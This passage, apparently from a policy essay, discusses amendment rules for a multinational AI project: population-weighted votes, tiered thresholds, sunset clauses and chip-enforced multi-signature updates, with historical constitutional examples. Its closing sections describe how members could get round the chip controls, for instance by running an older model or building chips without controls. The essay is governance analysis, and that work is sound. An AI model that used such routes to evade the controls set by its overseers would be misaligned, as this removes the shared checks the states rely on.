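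Suppose the AI project distributed half of its votes equally among members and half by population. At the start, the nine founders would have all the votes. If the project grew to forty members with 4 billion people between them, and the founders had 780 million, the founders' combined share would fall to 21 per cent, too little to block an amendment that needed two-thirds of the votes. New Zealand, with 5 million people, would have 1.3 per cent.

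Recalculating voting weights works only if no member has to approve the new weights. If they counted as an amendment, a founder could veto a cut to its own weight. The treaty should therefore specify the formula, the source of the figures and the dates when new weights take effect. It should also protect the amendment threshold, because a founder whose share was falling could otherwise ask for a higher one, as the United States did at the IMF.

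A formula can also help a faction. If votes depended on computing power, members would have a reason to build data centres to win control, which might encourage the race the project was meant to prevent. Population is harder to increase quickly, unless Forethought's speculation about digital citizens comes true and the formula counts them. A cap on any one member's share of the vote would limit the damage from any bad formula.

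### Separate thresholds for separate provisions

The members could make some parts of the rule harder to amend than others. Dixon and Landau (2018) argue in *Tiered Constitutional Design* that most of a constitution should be fairly easy to amend, but a small core should have extra protection. A single moderate threshold may be too high for routine updates and too low to prevent abuse. In Zimbabwe, for example, a two-thirds requirement did not stop Robert Mugabe's party from abolishing the Senate and the office of prime minister in the 1980s.

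South Africa requires two-thirds of the National Assembly for most constitutional amendments. Changing the constitution's founding values or the amendment rule itself requires three-quarters of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces. Hungary's four-fifths requirement lacked this kind of protection, which allowed Fidesz to repeal it.

Dixon and Landau would reserve the strongest protection for what is essential to competitive democracy, such as free elections and independent courts. In an AI project, the most protected provisions might be the amendment rule, the tribunal's independence, and the ban on using the AI against any member. The list of approving governments should be easier to amend, because it is among the parts most likely to go out of date. Technical limits could be easier still to change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a smaller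 majority could adjust a number within a set range. In the earlier example of the hundred-drone limit, a simple majority could then lower the limit as drones improved, but not raise it.

The founding states would want to put their own names in the part that is hardest to amend. Dixon and Landau warn that putting too much there turns a tiered constitution back into a rigid one.

Somebody also has to decide which threshold applies to a proposal. In California, voters can propose an "amendment" to the state constitution by petition, while a more fundamental "revision" must start in the legislature. In 2009, the state's highest court treated a ban on same-sex marriage as an amendment, partly because it did not alter the structure of government. Dixon and Landau find the distinction hard to justify, since minorities may need more protection from popular votes than government institutions do. An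 AI project would have similar disputes over new definitions of "deployment". Judges can also remove even the highest protection. Honduras had an unamendable ban on second presidential terms until its Supreme Court struck it down in 2015.

### Delays and reviews

A delay before an amendment takes effect gives members time to challenge it in the tribunal, persuade others to reconsider or prepare to leave. It is most useful against a majority that formed in a crisis and may soon break up. It would not have stopped Fidesz, whose majority lasted for years. Urgent repairs would need a faster procedure, perhaps with a time limit like the thirty-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft.

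In a 2022 essay on the legal blog Balkinization, a scholar who co-wrote *Tiered Constitutional Design* argues that amendment rules should be "time-sensitive" as well as tiered. The threshold could, for example, fall the longer a proposal keeps its support. If adding an approver needed nine signatures at first, eight after a year and seven after two years, one objector could delay Brazil's request for a year and two could delay it for two years. Three could block it for good, so a bloc of six could never act alone.

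The founders could also have a full veto for a fixed period. Dixon and Landau note that parties may have little reason to invest in a new constitution that is too easy to amend, and that a temporary freeze on amendments can help. The American Constitution protected certain provisions on slavery from amendment until 1808. A ten-year veto would give the Dutch a reason to sign, and like South Africa's temporary guarantees, it would have an end date from the start.

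Whoever benefits from a temporary power will be tempted to extend it. The Irish Free State's 1922 constitution let parliament amend it without a referendum for the first eight years. In 1929, parliament used that power to extend the period to sixteen years. To guard against this, the project's chips could reject any update that postponed the end date, and the treaty could put the date in the part that is hardest to amend.

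A scheduled review gives members a chance to replace the rule even if it has no planned end. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that states bound by fixed-term commitments should promise to renew them some time before they expire, so that the others have some warning if one refuses. A project whose first agreement lasted fifteen years could hold its review in year thirteen.

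The agreement also has to specify what happens if the review fails, but Forethought's interim treaty does not. Keeping the founders' rule would reward founders that refused every alternative, and letting it lapse would remove a shared safeguard. A better default is a rule that still restrains the AI but no longer depends on the founders. For example, approvals could pass to a council of nine governments that the forty members elect for limited terms, while the ban on using the AI against a member stays in force.

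If chips enforce the rule, the nine founders could sign this default at the start and date it to take effect in the sixteenth year. The pre-signed version should change only the list of approvers and the number of signatures required, because technical rules written fifteen years earlier would be out of date. The chips would also have to reject any extension of the founders' list beyond that date.

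Newcomers that expected to do well in council elections might then reject every compromise at the review and wait for the default. The default would therefore likely become the long-term rule, and the founders would probably bargain over it at the signing as hard as over their vetoes.

### A tenth state asks for equal rights

Suppose Brazil, one of the forty members, asks for the same approval rights as the founders. New Zealand objects, and the other thirty-eight members support Brazil.

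Under the basic chip scheme, an update needs signatures from all nine founders, but a majority can extend the current version. If eight sign an update that adds Brazil but New Zealand refuses, the chips reject it. At least five founders must then extend the current version before it expires, or everyone's chips will lock down. The other eight could try to pressure New Zealand by refusing to extend, but this would also stop their own data centres, and New Zealand probably has the fewest chips to lose. They are more likely to sign the extension, so Brazil stays out. They could still leave the scheme gradually by making chips without its controls, if they could manage the production themselves. The need for all nine signatures also makes this design the hardest for a hostile faction to use.

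Under a 7-of-9 scheme, the eight signatures are enough and Brazil prevails. New Zealand has to install the new version before the old one expires or lose the use of its chips. The update should also raise the number of required signatures from seven to eight. If it stayed at seven, a bloc of six could persuade one signatory outside the bloc to help admit an ally, and the six and their ally could then rewrite the rule on their own. The thirty non-founders that support Brazil have no part in the decision. If two more founders had sided with New Zealand, Brazil would have lost despite the support of thirty-six other members.

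In the third design, the model follows a treaty that lets twenty-seven of the forty members change the list of approvers after a one-year delay. Brazil's request passes with thirty-nine votes, including its own. New Zealand asks the tribunal to rule that the change breaches a protected provision, but the tribunal finds that it doesn't. Three registries certify the amendment, and a year after the vote the model begins to count Brazil's approval. The request would have passed even if all nine founders had voted against it, because only twenty-seven of the other thirty-one members' votes were needed.

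The same twenty-seven votes could remove New Zealand from the list unless the treaty set a higher threshold for removing an approver than for adding one. The third design also depends on every data centre using a model that consults the current treaty. The United States could keep an older model running on its own territory and ignore Brazil. The members could prevent this with chips that need a new licence every three months and accept only licences for the current version of the rules. The registries could issue those licences, but any three of the five could shut the project down by refusing to sign.
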